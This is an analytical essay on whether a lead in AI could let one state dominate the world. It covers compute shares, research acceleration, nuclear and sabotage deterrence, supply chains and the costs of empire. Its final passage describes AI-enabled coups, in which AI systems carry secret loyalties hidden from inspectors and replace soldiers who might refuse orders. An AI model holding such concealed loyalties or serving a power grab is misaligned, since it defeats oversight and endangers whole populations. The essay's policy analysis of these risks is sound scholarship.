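Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The United States therefore had about three times as much as all other countries together, but this did not let it dictate to them.

China does better by other measures. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's economic winners*, about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. China also received nearly 70 per cent of AI patents in 2024 and 2025, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their value.

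The gap between the models themselves is small. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so American models are not always ahead. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models could complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months in September.

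The true gap is probably larger, because these comparisons cover only released models and the leading American companies have better ones in-house. Even if both countries had the same model, the one with more computing power would have an advantage. With five times the computing power, for example, the United States could run about five times as many copies.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an early Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds of development. That could still come true, but it looks doubtful, because a three-month lead can be closed at the present pace.

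### Is progress accelerating?

A three-month lead would be worth more if AI research were speeding up, and there is now fairly good evidence that it is. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The research organisation METR investigated the company from inside, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets its findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In an earlier calculation included in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimated that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI.

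Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict company code they haven't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

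*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a duller explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human progress at once. If so, the jump will not continue at the same rate. Two broader indexes of AI ability don't show the same break in trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). To explain the gap, METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining error also leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems.

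The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. On Epoch's index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement later, and AI coding assistants may have had little to do with the speed-up. Each company took the lead after its own speed-up, and neither has yet shown the repeated doublings that a runaway lead would require.

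Better measurements may not settle this soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Two companies with the same discovery

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). Anthropic had nearly the same result. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that one of the company's internal models found the core algorithm on 16 October without human help. In early December the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in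 some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

If one company were far ahead, it and its rival should not keep reaching the same results within days or weeks of each other. The companies use similar methods and chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and try their models on the same famous problems, so their models probably become able to solve a given problem at about the same time. Scientists without AI have often made simultaneous discoveries for similar reasons.

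These cases exaggerate how close the companies are. Everyone notices when two of them announce the same result, but a company that found something useful alone might keep quiet about it. A company can also hold back a finding until a competitor's announcement pushes it to publish. Even a ten-day lead would be enough if the takeoff lasted only days.

Both companies are American, however, so their rivalry makes it less likely that one company will rule the world but hardly weakens the United States. They told the American government about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public, so it had the benefit of both discoveries. Competition could widen the national lead by making each company work faster, but it could also narrow the lead, because every product they sell and every result they publish helps others catch up. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's pretraining record would give competitors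 a clearer picture of where the company stood, but published it anyway to help the industry agree on safety measures. Anthropic published its own record less than two weeks later.

### Slow adoption

Even a long lead in AI might not produce fast growth. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a broadly useful technology throughout their economies, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy partly by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. It had many ordinary engineers who could put them to work. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States.

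Such changes take decades. The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity was much better than steam. AI's economic effects may also take time, according to RAND. If the leader's growth rose steadily from 3 to 30 per cent over 20 years instead of jumping at once, the leader would need about twelve years, rather than four, to pass half of world output.

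Ding's argument also makes it less obvious who would win. CSET's *National power after AI* compares a major technology to a change in the environment, which helps some states and harms others depending on their resources, institutions and willingness to adapt. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching AGI first than about making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting them into machines. If adoption decides who wins, China could do very well because it has more factories, even though it has fewer chips.

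AI may spread faster than electricity did, though. An AI agent can use an office's existing software and follow instructions in ordinary language. A sufficiently capable one could also plan its own rollout. This makes decades of delay less likely for office work than for factories, hospitals and armies.

Slow adoption of AI at home delays the leader's growth, while slow copying abroad protects its lead. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But China, Japan and South Korea caught up quickly by copying, so followers with good institutions can do the same. An AI leader would mainly have to worry about countries like these.

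### Factories, laboratories and machines

AI can produce a design much faster than anyone can build it. Suppose that thinking takes up nine-tenths of the time needed to produce a new weapon, and building and testing take up the rest. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, the whole process becomes only about ten times faster. If building and testing took up half the original time instead, the process becomes only about twice as fast.

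Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre roughly one to five and a half. Robots could shorten these times, but they would have to be built first. A leader with superintelligence might therefore still depend for several years on factories, mines and power stations that other countries could match or attack. Hacking needs little besides computers, so an AI lead could affect cyberwarfare long before it affected tank production.

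Advocates of the dominance argument can reply that the leader does not need a bigger industry if it has much better weapons. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* even holds that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. The record of earlier military technology is more mixed.

### Wars that better technology did not win

In Vietnam the United States controlled the air for most of the war and dropped about three times as many tons of bombs as it had in the Second World War. It withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam won two years later. In Afghanistan, American forces had drones, satellites and night vision against fighters who mostly had rifles and home-made bombs, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 after twenty years of war. In both wars the weaker side could bear losses for longer, and the stronger side could not create a local government that survived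 without it.

Even the Gulf War is less simple than Aschenbrenner suggests. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's technology was so deadly partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly. He thought better-trained soldiers with the same equipment would have been much harder to destroy.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with only several hundred Spaniards, and he took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed a large part of the city's population. Spanish steel, guns and horses mattered a great deal, but so did the fact that the local states didn't unite against the Spaniards.

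The gap between human armies and superintelligence might be larger than the gap in any of these wars. A leader with millions of robots could also tolerate losses that American voters would not accept in Vietnam. Still, a technological lead has usually helped more with defeating an army than with controlling a country, as in Iraq after 2003.

### Gains that can turn into losses

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI does not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It divides the development of AGI into four phases and sets out five mechanisms through which the United States or China could gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops.

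It makes sense to count losses as well as gains, because the same policy can produce both. If the United States sells its best AI abroad, it earns money and makes other countries depend on it, but also helps them catch up. If it keeps the technology at home, it slows copying but drives customers towards Chinese models that are only a few months behind. Allies it excludes would also have less reason to keep supplying the chips and machines its lead depends on.

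A government must also be able to use what its companies have built. Segal points out that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

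## How other states could check an AI leader

Disputes like this one slow a government down and give other countries more time to respond. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026), an online essay, argues that timing would largely determine whether anyone could restrain an AI leader. The leader escapes restraint if its power grows past a self-sustaining level, which the essay calls "escape velocity", before its rivals can recognise the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

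Suppose America's rivals need five years to respond: one to recognise the danger, one to agree and three to arm. If the American economy grew at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world's at 3 per cent, the American share of world output would rise from 26 per cent to half in 3.9 years, about a year before the rivals were ready. If the American economy grew at a continuous 10 per cent instead, this would take about fifteen years, and the rivals could make several false starts and still be in time.

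The essay cites Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. They did well while they moved faster than their enemies could unite against them, and lost once they slowed down. These conquerors gave plenty of warning by invading their neighbours, but a country that pulled ahead through research and economic growth might attack nobody, so other governments could take much longer to agree that they were in danger.

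A reader of the essay adds that copies of one AI system could probably coordinate much better than people, or than AIs from different companies. If so, the leader could grow without the internal confusion that usually slows very large organisations, while an alliance would still have to make different systems and governments work together.

The essay proposes a country's share of AI computing power as one sign of how close it is to escaping. The United States already has by far the largest share but still cannot dictate to China. The power a leader needs depends on what its rivals can do to it, and a nuclear-armed rival can do enormous damage without building anything new.

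### Why a small nuclear force may be enough

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to let a country conquer a nuclear power.

His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half as many people as South Korea, and about 2 per cent as many as China. Before 1945, a country like that could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but it has not been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his weapons.

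North Korea does not have to match the American economy to deter an attack, because it could destroy cities without first defeating the army that protects them. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a government facing conquest probably does.

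*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's choice as a formula. Suppose a first strike has a probability π of destroying all the enemy's weapons, costs I to carry out, and brings damage D if it fails. It is worthwhile only if the attacker values victory at more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the first strike succeeds | Value of victory needed to justify it |
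|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

A larger economy does not reduce D, since a rich country has at least as much to lose as a poor one. The extra wealth helps the attacker only if it can fund a first strike that is nearly certain to succeed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats a race to AGI as more dangerous than a nuclear standoff. It assumes that the winner would be too dominant for anyone to strike back, so waiting would not make either side safer. That would follow if AGI could overcome nuclear retaliation, but Fearon denies that it could.

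### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

AI might help an attacker find and destroy nuclear weapons, cut them off from the leaders who would order their use, or intercept the missiles carrying them. Luisa Rodriguez discussed these possibilities with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

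Missile submarines are safe mainly because they are hard to find, and truck-mounted missiles because they can move. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and locate every mobile launcher. Aschenbrenner expected billions of tiny drones to disable the weapons once AI had found them. LawAI, a legal research institute, is unsure whether this would work, but notes that success would leave only one nuclear power, which could demand tribute from other countries or annex them.

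Fearon replies that the attacker would have to destroy almost everything at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work the first time. If an attack had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separately hidden launchers, an average of five would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher. The defender could also add decoys and choose its launchers' routes at random.

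These odds assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A single discovery that revealed every submarine would give the attacker a much better chance. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining so much sensor data may be too hard for any computer. Such arguments became a little less secure in October 2026, when OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that theorists had overestimated how long some hard problems must take to solve. But even a much faster computer could not supply information the sensors never collected.

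An attack on command systems could use a single flaw to disable many weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that swarms of autonomous weapons might knock out command centres very quickly. Fearon would disconnect command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect the remaining links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which makes the encryption look less dependable, but the security of properly used random codes does not rely on a hard mathematical problem. Fearon also thinks the effects of an attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. An AI that could brainwash a country's leaders would have little need to disable its missiles, and Fearon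 admits that he has no answer to such an AI.

Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of an enemy's 600 warheads, and defences then stopped 90 per cent of the rest. Three would still get through on average, and the chance that none did would be only about 5 per cent. The enemy could also add decoys, or use something other than missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

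But countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a new class of American missile submarine. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found new weaknesses every few months, the navy could not redesign its submarines quickly enough. Some defences are much faster, such as dispersing weapons, keeping bombers in the air or, as one of Fearon's colleagues suggests, moving missile submarines into large lakes. But a country with weaker AI might not know that it needed these defences until the attack began.

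Other writers are also divided. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance that sole possession of superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage below 10 per cent. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelmed every enemy system. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, which is a reason to doubt any precise estimate, including Delaney's. Fearon's argument seems strong if the leader is a few years ahead, but it is weaker if the leader has had decades to fill the seas with sensors, because it would then have a lot of new hardware as well as better software.

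Even a secure deterrent protects only some countries from some dangers. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their nuclear threats are believable mainly when their survival is at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a position in which a leader could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Such a leader might be able to shut down a rival's power grid or win every conventional battle. A nuclear power could avoid conquest but still have to give way on trade, distant territory or the fate of its allies.

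### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Other states might prefer to stop the leader before it had such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China can already do this. Each must expect the other to disable any AI project that seems to threaten its survival. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

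Other states would begin with spying, then move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. If these failed, they might bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader could protect its data centres by building them deep underground, but this could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the threat as clear and limited as possible. Each government would tell the others which steps it might take. Governments would also build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that could distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. The standoff is supposed to last only until governments can agree on something safer.

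The threat works only if a state can detect a dangerous project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the necessary data centres are enormous and that most AI companies' security is poor enough for a capable government to spy on them. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what the AI inside it can do. Anthropic's internal model found its algorithm for 3-SAT ten days before OpenAI announced the same kind of result, and an outsider without a spy would not have known. If companies improve their security, rivals will know less and may have to act on suspicion.

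It is also unclear when a state should act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, another AI researcher, objects that this process might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas AI is taking over research gradually, and states could honestly disagree about when people stopped being in charge.

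Mazarr also objects that sabotage could escalate. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and he and two RAND colleagues have warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the Cold War, each side was safer because it could strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant readiness to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are partly right, but a public promise to attack would give a nervous government another reason to expect an attack.

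The threat of sabotage might not deter anyone either. A country that gives up its programme has no chance of finishing it, so it may prefer to continue even if it has only a one-in-five chance of finishing before its rivals can stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the programme and make it more expensive. This may give rivals more time, but it would be much less reliable than nuclear deterrence.

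### Preventive war

A state that had lost hope of sabotaging a rival or catching up might go to war. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that this is unlikely. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's, so preventive war could help the leader as well as hold it back. Perhaps the leader would be more willing to attack because it would already have AGI and know what was at stake, whereas its rival would be risking war over something that might never arrive.

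According to a later version of the same study, described by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a government's temptation to attack would depend on how large the shift in power would be, whether force could prevent it, what it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the army, rival states have more time to catch up and less reason to fight.

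Chinese leaders do not currently seem to think this way. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the first condition for deterrence by sabotage is that China expects superintelligence to disempower it, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or the country would stop being a great power. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, suggests that China may be content to follow the United States closely and profit from its discoveries. These attitudes could change quickly if an intelligence explosion were obviously under way.

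In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence should expect rival states to try to stop it. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have good reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding a nuclear war.

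The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. But the argument for racing assumes that rivals understand what is happening. Secrecy is hard at the necessary scale, and if the race is close, the United States may lose it. This is a good reply to anyone who promises a safe and certain American victory, but it is weaker against someone who accepts a risk of war because they think a Chinese monopoly would be worse.

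Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. An agreement could therefore hold if both sides could verify it. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree, arguing in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. So far the evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe, since the most capable systems come from companies that sell them to the public.

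Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the collection that a long period of uncertainty about who can do what is more dangerous than rapid, visible progress towards AGI. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps assumes that governments can observe roughly how capable each other's systems are, but the leading companies now keep their best models to themselves. If rivals can't see the progress, faster development would give them less time to respond without making them any better informed.

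RAND researchers prefer making attacks pointless to threatening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would also have countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Dispersing and fortifying data centres would give a rival less reason to strike, but it would also protect a country that was trying to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want data centres to stay vulnerable, and a weaker state would probably agree.

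### Spies and open models

Copying the leader is much less dangerous than attacking it. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading AI companies were years away from being able to keep out the most sophisticated state attackers. The developer of a stolen model still has it, but the thief gets months of research and computing for very little money. Rival countries can also hire AI experts. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that elite AI engineers and data scientists number only in the hundreds, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of America's top researchers are Chinese nationals.

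A stolen model would be most useful to a country with enough chips to run it, and China has far fewer chips than the United States. A single theft could close today's gap, but if AI sped up research in an intelligence explosion, models would go out of date much sooner and China would have to keep stealing them.

Open-weight models spread AI legally and to far more countries. The best ones lag the leading models by only a few months, so even a small state can have a capable system without asking the United States for permission. Mazarr says Chinese experts expect open models to bring lasting influence abroad. The escape velocity essay describes a recent coalition of large AI companies in support of open models as a partly symbolic attempt to resist Anthropic.

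But nobody has to publish the next model. A company with a large lead could earn more by keeping the model private, and a government might forbid its release for safety reasons. Open models also don't relieve the shortage of chips. They protect well against a company that wants to charge high prices, but much less well against a state that keeps its best systems for its army.

### Chips and supply chains

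Ferguson lists advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them among the main physical limits on the AI race. China cannot buy ASML's best machines, but its manufacturer SMIC has produced fairly advanced chips with older equipment, at a higher cost and with more defects. In 2025 Huawei began to sell a system that links 384 of its own AI chips. The system makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it uses a lot of electricity. Mazarr expects such combinations of chips to matter about as much as the power of each chip.

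American policy has both slowed and helped this effort. Export restrictions deprive Chinese companies of foreign chips, but they also guarantee customers for Chinese ones. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was well ahead of most Chinese chips. But by November 2026 his administration was tightening restrictions again. China can probably remain a serious competitor if progress stays near its present pace. If a small lead in computing power soon brings a large lead in everything else, China may not have time to build the factories it needs.

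The leader depends on foreign suppliers as well. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and much of the memory that AI chips need comes from South Korea. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A war over Taiwan would also block it, even if no one meant to cut off the supply, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race makes such a war more likely.

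Even cheap parts can give a state leverage. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in the autumn of 2025, China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plants. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products. Carmakers soon ran short, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control. China's limits on rare earth exports had a similar effect on the United States that year.

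This kind of leverage lasts only until the leader finds another supplier. A new chip factory takes years to build, but the Taiwanese company TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Other countries would therefore have to use their leverage fairly early, while they were still earning a lot from sales to the leader.

### Coalitions of middle powers

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together deny almost anyone the means to make advanced chips, but they are much less able to build a competing AI industry. All countries other than the United States and China combined had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Ferguson writes that Europe effectively has only one AI company, Mistral in France, and that Mistral's most advanced model ranked 114th on one comparison of language models in 2026.

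The United States still needs these countries, because it produces less than half of world output on its own and more than half with its allies. In return for their machines and markets, they could ask for a share of the computing power, access to the best models or a say in how the United States used those models. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together so that the great powers could not dictate to each of them separately.

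So far they have done little of the kind. The European Union, Japan and South Korea largely accepted American tariffs in 2025, and all of them rely on the United States for defence. Japan and South Korea have more reason to fear China, which is close to them, than the United States, which is a distant ally. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over their sale. A country that stopped its exports would lose money at once but would share the benefit of restraining the leader with every other country.

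According to the escape velocity essay, China and the middle powers would have many chances to form a coalition if the transition to superintelligence takes decades, but few if it is fast. Among the middle powers, Japan and South Korea also have the technology to build nuclear weapons, which would protect them from invasion even without a coalition. If they came to doubt the intentions of the United States, their ally, a growing American lead in AI might lead them to build these weapons, though each country would be vulnerable while it was building its first.

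### What a growing lead changes

Most of these checks weaken as the leader pulls ahead. Stolen models go out of date sooner, the leader can replace foreign suppliers, and its allies have less to offer. Better AI would also help it protect its data centres from sabotage. In Sytsma's simulations, obstructing a leader with self-improving AI seldom worked once the gap was fivefold. Governments would therefore have to act while still unsure whether the danger was real, which alliances have usually been bad at.

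The threat of nuclear retaliation does not weaken just because the leader's economy doubles. A force that can destroy ten cities is about as frightening to a country with half of world output as to one with a quarter. But deterrence could fail suddenly. An attacker that can destroy 90 per cent of its enemy's nuclear weapons still has good reason to hold back, but it loses that reason once it can reliably destroy all of them. Other states might not know when the leader had reached that point.

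So a large but incomplete lead in AI would most likely make the leader a very strong hegemon, but leave a few nuclear-armed states that it could not safely invade. To create a world state, the leader would have to disarm those states or persuade them to join.

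## From dominance to lasting rule

If the leader disarmed the other states so that no state or coalition could resist, it would then have to govern about eight billion people, most of whom had never asked for its rule. Strong states have often conquered much weaker peoples, then given up the territory decades later because holding it was too great a burden.

### Why empires stop growing

The American political scientist Robert Gilpin explained this pattern in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state expands until the next piece of territory would bring in no more than it costs to take and keep. It usually takes the nearest and richest places first, so later conquests tend to bring in less. They also cost more, because supply lines get longer and the state makes more enemies.

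Gilpin thought the empire's position then tends to get worse. Subjects and rivals adopt the weapons and methods that gave it an advantage. Its own citizens get used to prosperity and want to spend less on the army. Eventually the cost of keeping the empire grows faster than the income that pays for it.

The European empires broke up in roughly this way, and nationalism did much to raise their costs. Around 1900 Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants and a mostly Indian army. This was cheap as long as enough Indians cooperated. By the 1940s a mass independence movement had made their cooperation unreliable. In February 1946 some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and Britain left India the next year.

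France tried harder to keep Algeria. It had more than 400,000 troops there, about one for every 25 inhabitants, and by 1960 it had largely defeated the rebels in the field. Algeria still became independent in 1962, because most French voters no longer thought keeping it was worth the money and the lives. Portuguese army officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew their government in 1974, and all of Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

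Outsiders helped end these empires. The Algerian rebels had bases in Tunisia and Morocco, and an American threat to withhold aid helped push the Dutch out of Indonesia. A ruler of the whole world would face no such interference, but it would need an enormous number of soldiers and police. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, the United States would need about 160 million to hold down the rest of the world, about 120 times the size of its active-duty military.

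If machines could do the same work, the problem would become producing enough of them. At $20,000 each, 160 million robots would cost $3.2 trillion, about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year. A country whose economy doubled every few years could probably afford that.

### The best size for a state

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore asked how many states would serve the world's people most cheaply. In their model, people are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and each state puts its government in the middle of its stretch.

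People benefit less from a government the further they are from it, whether in miles or in language, culture or opinion. If *g* is the most anyone can gain from government and *a* is the rate at which that gain shrinks with distance, then *ga* is the benefit a person loses per unit of distance. Each state also pays a fixed cost *k* for things such as a parliament and a tax office, and a larger state can split this cost among more people.

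With N equal states, each is 1/N long. Nobody lives further than 1/(2N) from the government, and the average distance is 1/(4N). The total cost is therefore

ga/(4N) + kN.

One state costs ga/4 + k, and two cost ga/8 + 2k. A single state is therefore better only if k is greater than ga/8, meaning that a second government would cost more to run than people would gain from having a government closer to them.

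AI could make distant regions easier to govern. Machine translation and instant advice in any language would help a government deal with faraway people it now serves badly. But AI could also reduce the fixed cost of running a state, since a country of a million people might run good ministries with very few officials. That would make small states more attractive, as some invented numbers illustrate.

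| | ga | k | Cost of one state | Cost of two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| AI reduces only the cost of distance | 25 | 5 | 11.25 | 13.1 |
| AI reduces both costs equally | 25 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

It is hard to tell which cost AI would reduce more. The part of *ga* that comes from disagreement seems hard to reduce, because translation does not make people want the same laws. So there is no clear reason to think AI would lead countries to merge for the sake of efficiency.

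Voters may also choose to have more states than would be cheapest. People far from the capital pay the same taxes as everyone else but get less in return, so they have a reason to secede. Alesina and Spolaore therefore expected democracy to increase the number of countries, which is consistent with the increase since 1945.

They expected the opposite from rulers who want only to keep the most revenue. Such rulers must still satisfy some fraction of their subjects, δ, to stay in power. As a group, they do better with one state than with two if k is greater than gaδ/4. When δ is one half, this is the same condition as before. With the first row's costs, one state is better for them if they need to satisfy less than a fifth of the population.

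AI might change δ more than any other term. If machines collected the taxes and put down the revolts, δ would approach zero, and rulers would do best with a single world state no matter how much its distant subjects disliked it. The model leaves out war, so it does not explain how one of these rulers would get rid of the others.

### Rule without willing people

Wendt's claim that an unequal empire cannot last depends on repression staying expensive and risky. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and ordered special forces to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Their officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

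*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A president or general could replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helped build the systems could give them secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to find. A few people might also have sole use of the most capable AI, which would make them far better than anyone else at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Most coups have needed at least the passive support of many soldiers, but a coup of this kind might need only control over the AI systems.

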